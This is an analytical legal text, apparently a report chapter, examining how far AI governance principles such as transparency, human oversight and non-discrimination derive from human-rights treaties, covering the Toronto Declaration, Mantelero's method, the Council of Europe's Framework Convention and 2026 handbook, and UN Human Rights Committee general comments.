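Five months earlier, Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now had launched a declaration with a firmer legal basis. The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, concentrates on one right and cites its sources in notes. According to Access Now (2018), human-rights activists and academics sat on the drafting committee, and Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed the text by its launch.

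The declaration takes its definition of discrimination from the UN Human Rights Committee's 1989 general comment, which describes it as a distinction on a ground such as race, sex or "other status" that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because the definition includes effect, it covers software that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. The declaration also cites the Committee's broad reading of Article 26 of the ICCPR, and concludes that states must not use discriminatory tools or require companies to use them.

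For public bodies, that conclusion follows from the Committee's reading. But the Committee accepts differences in treatment that are reasonable and objective. The Declaration does not discuss such differences, and many disputes about a scoring system would be about whether a difference meets that standard.

A note in the Declaration also cites Article 8 of the Universal Declaration and Article 2(3) of the Covenant, among other treaty provisions, in support of the rule that victims must have access to prompt and effective remedies.

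Its other demands have weaker sources:

- **Transparency and explainability.** States "must" ensure the "maximum possible transparency" in public uses of machine learning, including explainability. The drafters cited no article for this. The only note to the passage refers to a 2017 report by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University.
- **Impact assessment.** The sources are another AI Now framework and Articles 25 and 35 of the GDPR.
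- **Company duties.** These come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

The drafters could have made a stronger argument for explainability by inferring a duty to explain from Article 2(3) of the ICCPR, much as the Council of Europe handbook does from Article 13 of the European Convention. Their section on remedies observed that people may not know how an opaque system reached a decision or whether it discriminated, and that the body using the system may be unable to explain it either.

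The drafters used "must" both for duties based on the Covenant and for duties based on a research institute's recommendation, so a reader who skips the notes cannot tell them apart. They also did not cite the European Convention, which means a lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights would have to rework the equality argument under the Convention's narrower Article 14.

### Harms listed under individual rights

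*Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Andersen) is a longer report from the same year, for which Access Now started from the rights and looked for harms. It groups the effects of AI under twelve headings, quoting mainly from the ICCPR and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, with the matching articles of the Universal Declaration in notes. It mostly leaves out regional treaties such as the European Convention so that it can apply universally. The main exception is a right to data protection, which comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

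Some entries describe real events. Under expression, Andersen lists YouTube's removal of more than 100,000 videos documenting atrocities in Syria. Under equality, Andersen lists a test in which Amazon's facial-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. People of colour made up 38% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. Other entries are speculative, such as the suggestion that reproductive screening could stop some people from marrying.

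The list shows how many rights AI can affect, but not every effect on a right is a violation. Because YouTube is a private company, a complaint about the deleted videos would have to show that a government had pressed for their removal or had failed to meet a positive obligation. Most entries also describe an interference without addressing whether it is justified. An exception is round-the-clock monitoring of the general population, which Andersen considers neither necessary nor proportionate for preventing crime.

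The choice of rights also dated quickly. Andersen omitted social security because she had found no documented violation and foresaw none in the near future. Yet she mentions in the same report that US authorities were already using automated systems to decide who was eligible for food assistance. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI less than two years later, though mainly on privacy grounds.

The report's recommendations rely much less on the articles. They call for a human in the loop in all government uses of AI, and for governments to avoid any system that a person cannot meaningfully understand. The report presents the right to an explanation and the right to object to automated decisions as rights under the GDPR and similar laws. Andersen comes close to deriving explainability from the Covenant only when discussing fair trials, arguing that a trial may not have been fair if the authority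 itself cannot articulate the reasons for a person's sentence. This is a plausible reading of Article 14, but it does not extend to decisions made outside the courts.

### How many documents use human rights

These three documents come from campaign groups, which have more reason than most authors to cite human rights. Jones cites a broader review of 36 prominent lists, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published in 2020. It sorted the principles into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology. It also found that 64% of the lists referred to human rights, but only 14% used them as a framework.

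Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, examined a larger and more mixed set of 99 initiatives, including statutes, national strategies and company codes as well as lists of principles. Some were not specifically about AI. Lane found most of them in two public databases and added others from academic literature and the media. All were available in English and dated from before June 2022. Lane used legal analysis to compare them at international, regional and national level, and did not code them or calculate percentages. The study therefore cannot update the 64% and 14% figures, but it gives a better idea of what a mention of human rights means.

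Lane found that many initiatives discuss human rights but far fewer set concrete standards. Singapore's 2020 model framework for AI governance, for example, lists respect for international human rights in an annex but does not mention it in the main text. The legally binding texts dealt almost exclusively with privacy and data protection. The main exception was the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft.

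Lane found that the texts often confirm that states' human-rights obligations apply to AI but rarely explain what a government must do to meet them. Some of the more specific texts direct governments to regulate companies. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, for instance, calls on states to ensure that others follow its standards, and provides that businesses should carry out due diligence and ethical impact assessments.

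Companies were in a more uncertain position, because international human-rights law places no binding obligations on them. Lane observes that cases on states' positive obligations very rarely spell out what a company should have done. The UN Guiding Principles do address companies directly. Under them, each company should commit publicly to human rights, look for and prevent harm through due diligence, and provide remedies for harm it has caused. But the principles apply to every kind of business, so they contain nothing specific to AI.

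Lane credits two texts with filling part of this gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, published guidance on due diligence in 2021. The Toronto Declaration tells companies to submit high-risk systems to outside auditors and to abandon a system whose risks they cannot reduce. Even there, Lane found it unclear who should receive the technical details that companies disclose. Many of the other initiatives provided for only limited supervision and enforcement.

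Lane found that documents based on ethics sometimes explained how to achieve transparency and accountability in more detail than human-rights law does, and suggests that human-rights law could draw on them. This finding counts against the claim that AI principles derive from human rights, because it suggests that much of the detail in those two principles came from outside human-rights law, even if it is compatible with that law.

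Since January 2021, Danish law has required large companies to report on their data ethics policies or explain why they have none. Parliament based this duty partly on the recommendations of an expert group on data ethics, and no one had to show that a human-rights article required it.

### Citation without derivation

A common weakness of these documents is that they cite human-rights law without showing how their rules follow from it. A company could praise the Universal Declaration at the start of its AI code and then require its engineers to record the origin of every dataset. The rule might be sensible, but the praise would not show that any article requires it. To show that, the code would have to name the article, give an authoritative interpretation of it and explain why that interpretation covers the system in question. The Toronto Declaration does this for discrimination by public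 bodies, but the Universal Guidelines do not do it for any of their twelve rules.

The number of declarations that endorse a principle measures agreement among their writers, but it does not make the principle legally binding. Companies and campaign groups cannot create customary international law by publishing lists of principles, because that law depends on the conduct of states. Declarations by governments are more relevant, but a government that chooses a non-binding text has usually chosen not to accept a legal duty.

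The documents were not written independently, either. The Public Voice's document listed the Toronto Declaration among its references, Access Now co-wrote that declaration and published Andersen's report, and the Harvard sample included all three. Lane notes that Norway's national strategy adopted the principles of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. If ten lists repeat a principle, far fewer than ten groups may have independently judged it to be right.

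Both comparisons also predate important legal developments. Lane wrote in 2022 that no international court had yet ruled on AI and human rights. The Strasbourg Court issued its facial-recognition judgment in 2023, and the Framework Convention followed in 2024.

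## How the Council of Europe derived AI principles from its treaties

The Council of Europe had an advantage over the campaign groups and companies that wrote early AI principles because it had been making human-rights treaties since 1950. Its lawyers could derive AI principles from texts that already bound governments. One scholar described in detail how to do this, and in 2024 the Council opened its own AI treaty for signature.

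### Mantelero's method

Mantelero (2020), in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework*, objected that people who wrote AI ethics codes had sometimes confused ethical principles with fundamental rights or renamed principles already in human-rights law. Ethical traditions also differ, and non-Western ones hardly figured in the debate. He thought human-rights law offered common values, detailed rules for particular fields, and regional courts that had applied them. He was also wary of human-rights documents that repeat words like "transparency" and "solidarity" without specifying what they require of an AI system.

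To derive AI principles from human rights, Mantelero started with the legal instruments that already govern fields such as health and data protection, and asked how well they address AI. Andersen, writing for Access Now in 2018, had instead taken each right in the abstract, such as privacy or free expression, and asked how AI might affect it. Lawyers in each field have already worked out what a right means there, and Mantelero thought that a regulator who started with the abstract right might overlook or duplicate their work. New AI rules would also fit more easily into existing law if they grew out of it.

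From there the method has four steps.

1. Survey the field (Mantelero calls this "mapping"). The researcher collects the binding treaties, together with the non-binding recommendations and guidelines that apply them.
2. Extract the key principles from those texts.
3. Restate each principle for AI. The principle remains valid, but people may need a new way of putting it into practice. Freedom of choice, for example, means little to someone who has to choose without any idea of how a system works.
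4. Compare the fields, and keep what they share as a common core for future AI law.

Mantelero tried this method on data protection and healthcare. On human control, his survey of data protection led to Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty as modernised by a 2018 protocol. Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken into consideration. Mantelero restated this as a design requirement under which developers must build AI products so that people can exercise the right, and officials must remain free to disregard a system's recommendations. The result for healthcare was weaker, because he had to list decision-making systems among the issues that existing instruments left unresolved or only partly addressed.

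The table sets the principles he found in the two fields side by side, with related ones in the same row.

| Data protection | Healthcare |
|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Primacy of the human being |
| Role of experts | Role of experts |
| Participation and democratic oversight | Public debate |
| Transparency and intelligibility | Private life and right to information |
| Human control and oversight | Only partly addressed |
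| Precaution and risk management | Only partly addressed |
| Accountability | – |
| Data minimisation and data quality | – |
| Algorithm vigilance (monitoring a system throughout its life) | – |
| – | Non-discrimination |
| – | Equitable access to care |
| – | Acceptability, beneficence and professional standards |

Only two principles have the same name in both columns. Non-discrimination, which the ICCPR and the European Convention state in some of their firmest wording, is a separate heading only under healthcare. This suggests the choice of fields strongly affects which principles result. Data protection law has always aimed to give people some control over the use of information, so a survey of it was bound to produce control, transparency and accountability. A survey of criminal justice would presumably have put the presumption of innocence near the top of its list. Mantelero presented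 the two fields as a first application of the method, and his list is best read as one.

### The Oviedo Convention and Convention 108+ as sources

Among the binding treaties in the survey, only the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, explicitly states the primacy of the human being. Its Article 2 places the interests and welfare of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science". Mantelero found this idea only implied in the data protection treaties, and he treated it as a direct consequence of respect for human dignity. For AI, this principle means that systems must serve humankind and that the people who create and use them must fully respect human rights. Several of the healthcare principles also match articles of the Oviedo Convention: Article 3 on equitable access to care, Article 4 on professional standards, and Article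 10 on private life and a patient's right to know the information collected about her health.

The principles of human control and accountability come largely from Convention 108+. Article 9 contains the rule on automated decisions and also gives people a right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. This right is much closer to a principle of explainability than anything in the Universal Declaration, the ICCPR or the European Convention. Convention 108+ also makes organisations that process data responsible for complying with it and for being able to demonstrate that they do. Mantelero extended this responsibility to everyone who develops, makes, owns or manages an AI system, and none of them can escape it because a machine made the decision. He also borrowed the treaty's approach to risk, in which an organisation first assesses the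 risks itself and then consults a supervisory authority if a high risk remains.

Several leading AI principles therefore come from specialised treaties, and a lawyer who relies on those treaties to support a principle must accept their limits. The first limit is subject matter, because Convention 108+ protects people with regard to their personal data. If a ministry used software to decide which villages would get flood defences, using only rainfall and terrain data, the villagers could not rely on Article 9, however much the decision affected them. Mantelero proposed that future law extend several of the principles to non-personal data.

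The 2018 protocol modernising the treaty was still not in force in January 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This limits Mantelero's method, which starts from binding instruments, because his best source for human control was the modernised treaty, which still lacked enough ratifications. People in the European Union have similar rights under the GDPR, but that is EU legislation, not a human-rights treaty.

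A principle from a specialised treaty can become part of the European Convention's right to private life through the Strasbourg Court's case law. The Court has repeatedly referred to the standards of Convention 108 when applying Article 8 to personal data, including in *S. and Marper*, and it has cited the Oviedo Convention in cases about medical treatment. This works best for the older data protection rules, such as limits on the purpose and length of storage. The original 1981 text of Convention 108 does not include the right concerning automated decisions, so citing the Court's older references to the treaty in support of that right would stretch their meaning.

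The method also mixes sources of very different weight. To restate the data protection principles for AI, Mantelero drew on seven non-binding texts that already contained AI principles, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a UNESCO study and a 2018 declaration by data protection regulators. Where a principle's detail comes mainly from these texts, the method shows only that the principle is compatible with human-rights treaties, not that it derives from those treaties.

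### From a recommendation to a treaty

The Committee of Ministers adopted the non-binding Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems in April 2020. It contains parallel sets of guidelines for states and companies. The guidelines broadly follow the life of a system, from data management through analysis and modelling to transparency, accountability and remedies, and they also cover precautionary measures and research. Mantelero cited the recommendation for the assumption behind his whole method, that the general principles of human-rights instruments should underpin all human activities, including innovation in AI.

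By then the same ministers had set up a committee, CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI matched risks to groups of articles in the European Convention. It dealt with liberty, fair trial, punishment without law and remedies under Articles 5, 6, 7 and 13; privacy and personal integrity under Article 8; expression and assembly under Articles 10 and 11; and discrimination under Article 14 and Protocol 12. For social and economic rights, it had to turn to the European Social Charter. This part of the study began from the rights, a starting point Mantelero had rejected.

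The committee also conceded that existing law did not explicitly guarantee several principles it considered essential, including human control and oversight, technical robustness, and transparency and explainability. The wording of the articles supports this, although the committee had some incentive to find gaps because it was considering whether a new treaty was needed. The concession counts against any claim that the familiar AI principles merely restate existing rights.

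CAHAI proposed the elements of a legal framework in December 2021, and a successor committee negotiated the text. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part, as did the European Union. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. Because none of the eleven is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, the drafters referred to the human-rights obligations that already apply to each party rather than writing the European Convention's articles into the new treaty.

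The Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty, lists the AI texts that the drafters took into account, including CM/Rec(2020)1, the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the G7's guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. The treaty therefore draws on both human-rights law and recent AI policy, though not all of its principles come from both.

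### Articles 6 to 13 of the Framework Convention

The treaty's preamble lists the Universal Declaration, the European Convention and the ICCPR among the instruments of which the signatories are "mindful" (Council of Europe, 2024). The principles in Articles 6 to 13 do not mention any of the three. The drafters' commentary in the Explanatory Report is the best evidence of where they thought each principle came from, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The last column of the table lists every provision of the three instruments that the drafters cited for each article.

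| Article | What each state must do | Provisions cited in the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 6. General approach | Implement the principles in a manner appropriate to its legal system | None |
| 7. Human dignity and individual autonomy | Adopt or maintain measures to respect both | Preambles of the UDHR and ICCPR; Protocol 13 to the ECHR |
| 8. Transparency and oversight | Have adequate requirements for both, including for identifying AI-generated content | None |
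| 9. Accountability and responsibility | Ensure both for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | ICCPR Art. 2; ECHR Arts. 13, 34, 41 and 46 |
| 10. Equality and non-discrimination | Ensure respect for existing equality law, and act to overcome inequalities | ICCPR Arts. 2, 24 and 26; ECHR Art. 14 and Protocol 12 |
| 11. Privacy and personal data protection | Protect privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards | ICCPR Art. 17; ECHR Art. 8 |
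| 12. Reliability | Take measures, as appropriate, to promote reliability and trust in outputs | None |
| 13. Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, as appropriate | None |

Article 6 is an instruction about the other seven articles and has no content of its own to trace to earlier treaties. The drafters said they deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. They also said that nothing in the treaty should affect existing human-rights obligations that overlap with the principles.

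For Article 7, the drafters described dignity as the universally agreed basis of human rights. The citations support that description, but a preamble does not give anyone a right they can claim, and the drafters did not cite Article 1 of the Universal Declaration, which would have been a natural choice. They added their own more specific demands that people who develop and use AI should not reduce individuals to "mere data points" or present AI systems as human in a way that interferes with dignity. The drafters treated autonomy as an aspect of dignity and cited no separate source for it. They included it because AI systems can imitate and manipulate people.

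Article 8 covers transparency and oversight, two of the most common AI principles. Its commentary cites no human-rights provision and instead justifies both principles by the nature of the technology, which can be complex, opaque, adaptable and partly autonomous. It gives examples of what a state might require, such as disclosure of a system's purpose, known limitations and training methods, or a list of the factors behind a decision. But states have to weigh transparency against trade secrets, privacy and national security, and where even a system's designers cannot trace how it reached a result, transparency becomes "a question of degree".

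The commentary on oversight is even looser. It counts laws, ethical guidelines, audits, certification schemes, public consultations and supervisory authorities as oversight, and only encourages states to provide for human oversight. A government could therefore satisfy Article 8 with an auditing programme and a regulator, without letting an official overrule a particular decision.

Transparency has a better claim to a basis in human rights under the treaty's later articles on remedies. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people affected by certain AI systems can get enough information to contest a decision, and here the drafters did refer to Article 2 of the ICCPR and Article 13 of the European Convention. Their commentary on Article 15, on procedural safeguards, also gives human review as an example of what an effective guarantee should include. This link is again inferred from the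 right to a remedy, and it is fairly narrow. It covers only systems that significantly affect human rights, and each state decides which systems those are.

The citations for Article 9 support less of it than the table might suggest. The drafters used them to explain that an adverse impact on human rights means a violation, as the ICCPR and the European Convention already understand that word. This connects accountability to the existing law on remedies. But the drafters also wanted states to make it possible to trace decisions back to specific people or organisations, and to ensure that those responsible consider risks in advance, and they cited no article for either demand. A court applying the European Convention might reach something similar through positive obligations, but it would have to develop that argument itself.

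Equality and privacy have a much firmer basis in existing law. The first paragraph of Article 10 requires respect for equality and the ban on discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", so it adopts the existing rules and the differences between them, including that Article 14 is narrower than Protocol 12. In the second paragraph, states undertake to adopt or maintain measures to overcome inequalities. The drafters insisted that it is not enough to avoid treating someone less favourably without an objective justification. This duty goes further than the usual discrimination complaint under either treaty, although the text limits it to what fits a state's existing obligations.

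For Article 11, the drafters cited the two privacy articles and then data protection law, such as Convention 108+ and the GDPR. They did not intend to require any particular set of rules, noting that privacy means somewhat different things in different legal systems, including secrecy, control over information and the protection of personality.

In the commentary on reliability, by contrast, the drafters discussed technical standards, certification and documentation, and repeatedly argued that these measures build justified public trust. They wanted developers to treat safety and security as core requirements from the design stage on, and they listed accuracy, robustness, data quality and cybersecurity as aspects of reliability. They did not connect any of this to existing rights, although faulty software in an ambulance control room could engage the right to life, and false entries in a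 police database could engage Article 8 of the European Convention. The principle more likely came from the OECD recommendation, which already included a principle of robustness, security and safety and also supplied the treaty's definition of an AI system.

Safe innovation has even less to do with individual rights. Article 13 is about "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under official supervision. The drafters listed benefits including legal certainty for innovators, help for small companies and a chance for regulators to learn. They also hoped to catch risks to privacy and other rights early. The article requires states to avoid adverse impacts on human rights, but that requirement is a condition on innovation policy, and none of the three instruments gives anyone a right to the policy itself. As general principles, then, neither reliability nor safe innovation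 is linked to a specific right in those instruments.

The treaty's wording partly reflects these differences. Under Articles 7 to 11, states "shall" or "undertake to" adopt or maintain measures. Under Article 12 they shall take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and under Article 13 each state "is called upon" to act. Article 8 is an exception because it imposes a full obligation without a cited human-rights source. The negotiating states were evidently willing to bind themselves to transparency and oversight whether or not an older right required them to.

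The treaty's Explanatory Report states that the drafters did not intend any provision to create "new human rights or human rights obligations", yet its commentary on Article 14 refers to "the specific new obligations in this Article". The two statements are compatible if the treaty gives governments new duties to protect existing rights. On that reading, a state has to arrange for AI systems to be transparent and reliable because this helps to protect rights such as privacy and equality, not because anyone has a human right to a transparent or reliable system. Nobody could therefore cite the treaty as proof that transparency was already part of the European Convention or the ICCPR.

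### Signatures, ratifications and enforcement

The treaty was not in force in late 2026 because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău.

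The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed individually, so those three will probably have to come from other European countries. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. A signature shows that a government supports the text and may ratify it later, but it does not oblige the government to carry out Articles 7 to 13.

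Even once in force, the treaty would work very differently from the European Convention on Human Rights. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each government would report to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The Conference could recommend how to interpret the text, but no international court would hear complaints from individuals. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Each state can choose whether to apply the principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

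A person harmed by an AI system will therefore still depend on the older treaties for an international remedy. If the new treaty enters into force, her lawyer could cite it before the European Court of Human Rights as evidence of what European states now consider proper practice, as lawyers already do with Convention 108. That argument is weak while the treaty has only one ratification.

### The 2026 handbook

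While governments considered ratification, the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH) examined how the European Convention applies to AI. According to the introduction to the online edition of the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*, a drafting group met five times between September 2024 and October 2025. The text is dated January 2026, and the printed edition appeared in April. The handbook divides the work of government into eight sectors and assigns articles to each.

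| Sector | Main rights under the European Convention and its protocols |
|---|---|
| Administration of justice | Fair trial (Art. 6); also liberty (Art. 5) and private life (Art. 8) |
| Law enforcement and public security | Liberty (Art. 5), private life (Art. 8), expression (Art. 10), assembly (Art. 11), remedy (Art. 13), free movement (Protocol 4, Art. 2) |
| Immigration and border control | Ban on torture and inhuman treatment (Art. 3), private life (Art. 8), remedy (Art. 13), non-discrimination (Art. 14), limits on expulsion (Protocol 4, Art. 4; Protocol 7, Art. 1) |
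| Democratic processes | Free elections (Protocol 1, Art. 3), expression (Art. 10); also Arts. 8, 11, 13 and 14 and Protocol 12 |
| Healthcare | Private life (Art. 8); also life (Art. 2), Art. 3 and non-discrimination (Art. 14) |
| Social services and welfare | Private and family life (Art. 8), liberty (Art. 5), property (Protocol 1, Art. 1); also Art. 3 |
| Education | Education (Protocol 1, Art. 2); also privacy and non-discrimination |
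| Labour and employment | Privacy, non-discrimination, expression, assembly and association |

Article 8 or the privacy it protects appears in every row, which fits because Article 8 has the most developed case law on data. Which other rights are at issue depends on who is using a system and for what. An opaque risk score raises a question of fair trial under Article 6 when a judge consults it. When an immigration officer consults the same kind of score, Article 6 does not apply, because the Strasbourg Court has held that decisions on the entry and removal of foreigners do not determine "civil rights and obligations". The foreigner has to rely on the right to a remedy under Article 13, which requires an arguable complaint under another article, such as a risk of torture in the country to which the state wants to send her.

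The Court has confirmed little of this. In its general chapter, the Council of Europe's handbook *Human rights and AI* says there is "as yet only limited guidance" from the Court and from the committee that monitors the European Social Charter. It adds that the Court has yet to address AI directly, although it has ruled on technologies with AI features, such as the facial recognition in *Glukhin*. The handbook also expressly avoids predicting how future cases will end. Most of the links it draws are therefore inferred. They carry some weight because a committee of member governments' representatives endorsed them, but they do not bind the Court.

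The footnotes often show where the established case law ends. In the chapter on courts, the Council of Europe advises that the use of AI must not hinder access to a court, and that states should ensure human oversight of decisions. For access, it relies on judgments under Article 6, including one against France over an electronic filing system whose faults had kept an applicant from lodging his case. For human oversight, even though this is a guide to the European Convention, it cites Article 9 of the data protection treaty, Convention 108+, as Mantelero had done.

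For border checks, the paper likewise draws on a 2016 opinion on airline passenger data by the consultative committee of Convention 108. It calls for a person to examine each automated match before the authorities treat a traveller as a terrorism suspect. The healthcare principle has a stronger legal basis. The Court has long treated consent to medical treatment as part of private life under Article 8, and Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention requires consent to be free and informed. The paper concludes that patients should receive enough detail to understand where and at what stages doctors use AI tools. No judgment has yet required this, but it is a short step from informed consent, and a court could easily take it.

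A rule on election deepfakes is harder to derive from the treaties. The handbook says governments should prohibit and punish political deepfakes, meaning deceptive AI-generated recordings or images distributed to influence a vote. This recommendation comes from a 2024 declaration by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The Court was more cautious in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), a case about foreign interference in elections. According to the handbook, the judges accepted that disinformation can seriously threaten democracy, but found no clear consensus on what specific action states must take against it, especially given the importance of free expression. A voter who complained to the Court that her government had failed to ban deepfakes could cite the right to free elections, but under current case law she would have difficulty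 showing that the right requires a ban.

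## How United Nations bodies apply the Covenant to algorithmic systems

The UN has no counterpart to the Framework Convention, so its human-rights bodies have had to apply the Covenant's 1966 text to algorithms. Where the text fell short, they have added recommendations. Governments have much more reason to follow some UN documents than others, though campaigners tend to quote both the interpretations and the recommendations as "the UN's position".

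### The legal weight of UN documents

From strongest to weakest, the documents rank roughly as follows.

1. The Covenant itself, which binds its parties.
2. The UN Human Rights Committee's views on individual complaints and its general comments.
3. The Committee's concluding observations, which advise a single state after a review of its record.
4. General Assembly resolutions. These are not binding as such, but governments adopt them, so they are some evidence of what governments accept.
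5. Reports by the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who heads the UN Human Rights Office, and by special rapporteurs, who are independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. States do not vote on what these reports conclude.

The order of the last two is debatable. Governments usually have to settle for vague wording to agree on a resolution, whereas a rapporteur can set out a full legal argument that a court may find persuasive.

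The weight of the second group is also disputed. *Freedom of Association Does Not Require State Authorisation* (Makiwa, 2026) reprints a UN press release according to which states that have joined the complaints protocol are legally obliged to comply with the Committee's views in good faith. Many governments do not accept that they have this obligation. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but did not have to follow it. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it declined to follow another UN committee's interpretation of the UN treaty against racial discrimination.

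### Personal data under Article 17

The Committee's main statement on personal data predates the web. Paragraph 10 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) derives four requirements from Article 17:

- The law must regulate how public authorities and private bodies gather and hold personal information on computers.
- States must keep information about a person's private life from anyone the law does not authorise to have it, and must prevent uses that are incompatible with the Covenant.
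- Everyone should be able to find out "in an intelligible form" what data automatic files hold about them, for what purposes, and who controls the files.
- Everyone should be able to request the correction or deletion of data that are wrong, or that someone collected or processed unlawfully.

These requirements give the privacy principle a firm basis under the Covenant and transparency a partial one. Ana, the invented benefit claimant with a fraud score of 78, could find out that the welfare office stores her postcode and uses it to look for fraud, and she could have an outdated address corrected. But the comment does not clearly entitle her to learn why her postcode adds 15 points, because it covers the data and their purpose, not the reasoning applied to them. She might not be able to have the score corrected either, since a prediction of risk is not plainly "incorrect" even if the inspector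 finds no fraud. She would do better to argue that the scoring is discriminatory and therefore unlawful, which would support a request for deletion.

In the same comment, the UN Human Rights Committee holds that an interference can be arbitrary even if domestic law allows it, and that it must be reasonable in the particular circumstances. Authorities should ask only for information that is essential in the interests of society, which is close to the modern principle of data minimisation. Legislation must specify in detail when an interference is permissible, and the designated authority must decide case by case. A programme that scans everyone's messages would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for case-by-case decisions. That requirement also offers some support for human oversight, though it does not say that an official has to make the decision personally.

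The American Civil Liberties Union has called for a new or updated general comment. Its *Informational Privacy in the Digital Age* argues that states and companies can now collect and combine information on a scale unimaginable in the 1980s, which raises questions about what counts as an interference. The criticism is fair, because in 1988 the Committee was thinking of files kept on people, whereas a shop's software can now infer a pregnancy from purchases without anyone having recorded it. The Committee's four most recent general comments cover liberty, life, assembly and association, so the 1988 text remains its general comment on privacy.

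### Public information and private opinions

The UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 comment on Article 19 supports transparency more directly. The Committee interprets the freedom to seek information to include a right of access to records held by public bodies, whatever their form, source or date. Other entities may count as public bodies when they carry out public functions. A newspaper that wanted the error rates of a ministry's risk-scoring software could therefore request them from the ministry, and perhaps from a contractor running the system on its behalf. The Committee also says governments should publish information of public interest without waiting for a request, give reasons for refusing requests, and provide a way to appeal refusals.

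This link between transparency and the Covenant is settled for existing public records, but it does not extend to a private bank's credit model. Even a ministry could withhold some details to protect the rights of others, possibly including a supplier's trade secrets, if it showed that secrecy was necessary. It would have more difficulty relying on an official secrets law, because the Committee considers it generally inappropriate for such laws to cover commercial information or scientific progress.

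The comment also prohibits any effort to coerce someone into holding or not holding an opinion. A video feed that steers users towards angrier content probably does not amount to coercion. The comment's rule that nobody may suffer the impairment of a Covenant right because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions" may matter more for algorithmic systems. If software inferred from a woman's reading habits that she supported a banned party, and officials refused her a passport as a result, she could rely on this rule even if the inference were wrong.

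The Committee says that restrictions on search engines and internet providers should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on certain systems are incompatible with Article 19. A lawyer could use this against a government that blocked a chatbot outright, but would have to infer that it covers chatbots, because the Committee was writing about systems that distribute information produced by people.

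### Surveillance of protests and associations

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* explicitly mentions facial recognition. The Committee reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by protesting in public, and that technology that identifies individuals in a crowd may infringe it. It took the same view of officials monitoring social media to find out who attended.

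The comment does not ban either practice, but it requires publicly accessible laws on information gathering, scrutiny by the courts, and independent and transparent oversight of any decision to collect, share or keep protesters' data. The authorities may never gather information to intimidate people who attend or might attend a protest. Protesters should be free to remain anonymous, for example by wearing masks, unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason. Police must also watch for and address discriminatory effects of their tactics, including those that involve new technologies.

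The Committee named facial recognition explicitly, which settled that the Covenant's right to privacy covers its use at protests. On human oversight, the comment requires that an independent body be able to examine the decision to collect the data, but it does not require an officer to check each match before the police act on it.

The Committee's footnote to its sentence on facial recognition cites only a 2020 report by the High Commissioner, and the Committee did not reach this position by deciding a complaint about the technology. A recommendation from the bottom of the ranking can therefore gain authority when the Committee adopts it. In its 2024 review of the United Kingdom, the Committee went further and called for an end to police use of facial recognition at protests.

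In November 2026, the Committee issued General Comment No. 38, on freedom of association. *UN Issues Progressive New Guidance on Freedom of Association* (Marquez, 2026) describes it as the Committee's first authoritative guidance on Article 22. According to the press release that Makiwa reprinted, the Committee warned that digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, and the use of AI and biometrics "without proper safeguards" can have chilling effects on this right. For instance, people may stay away from a trade union because they fear the authorities will identify its members. The Committee also stressed the need to protect associations' encrypted communications and anonymity.

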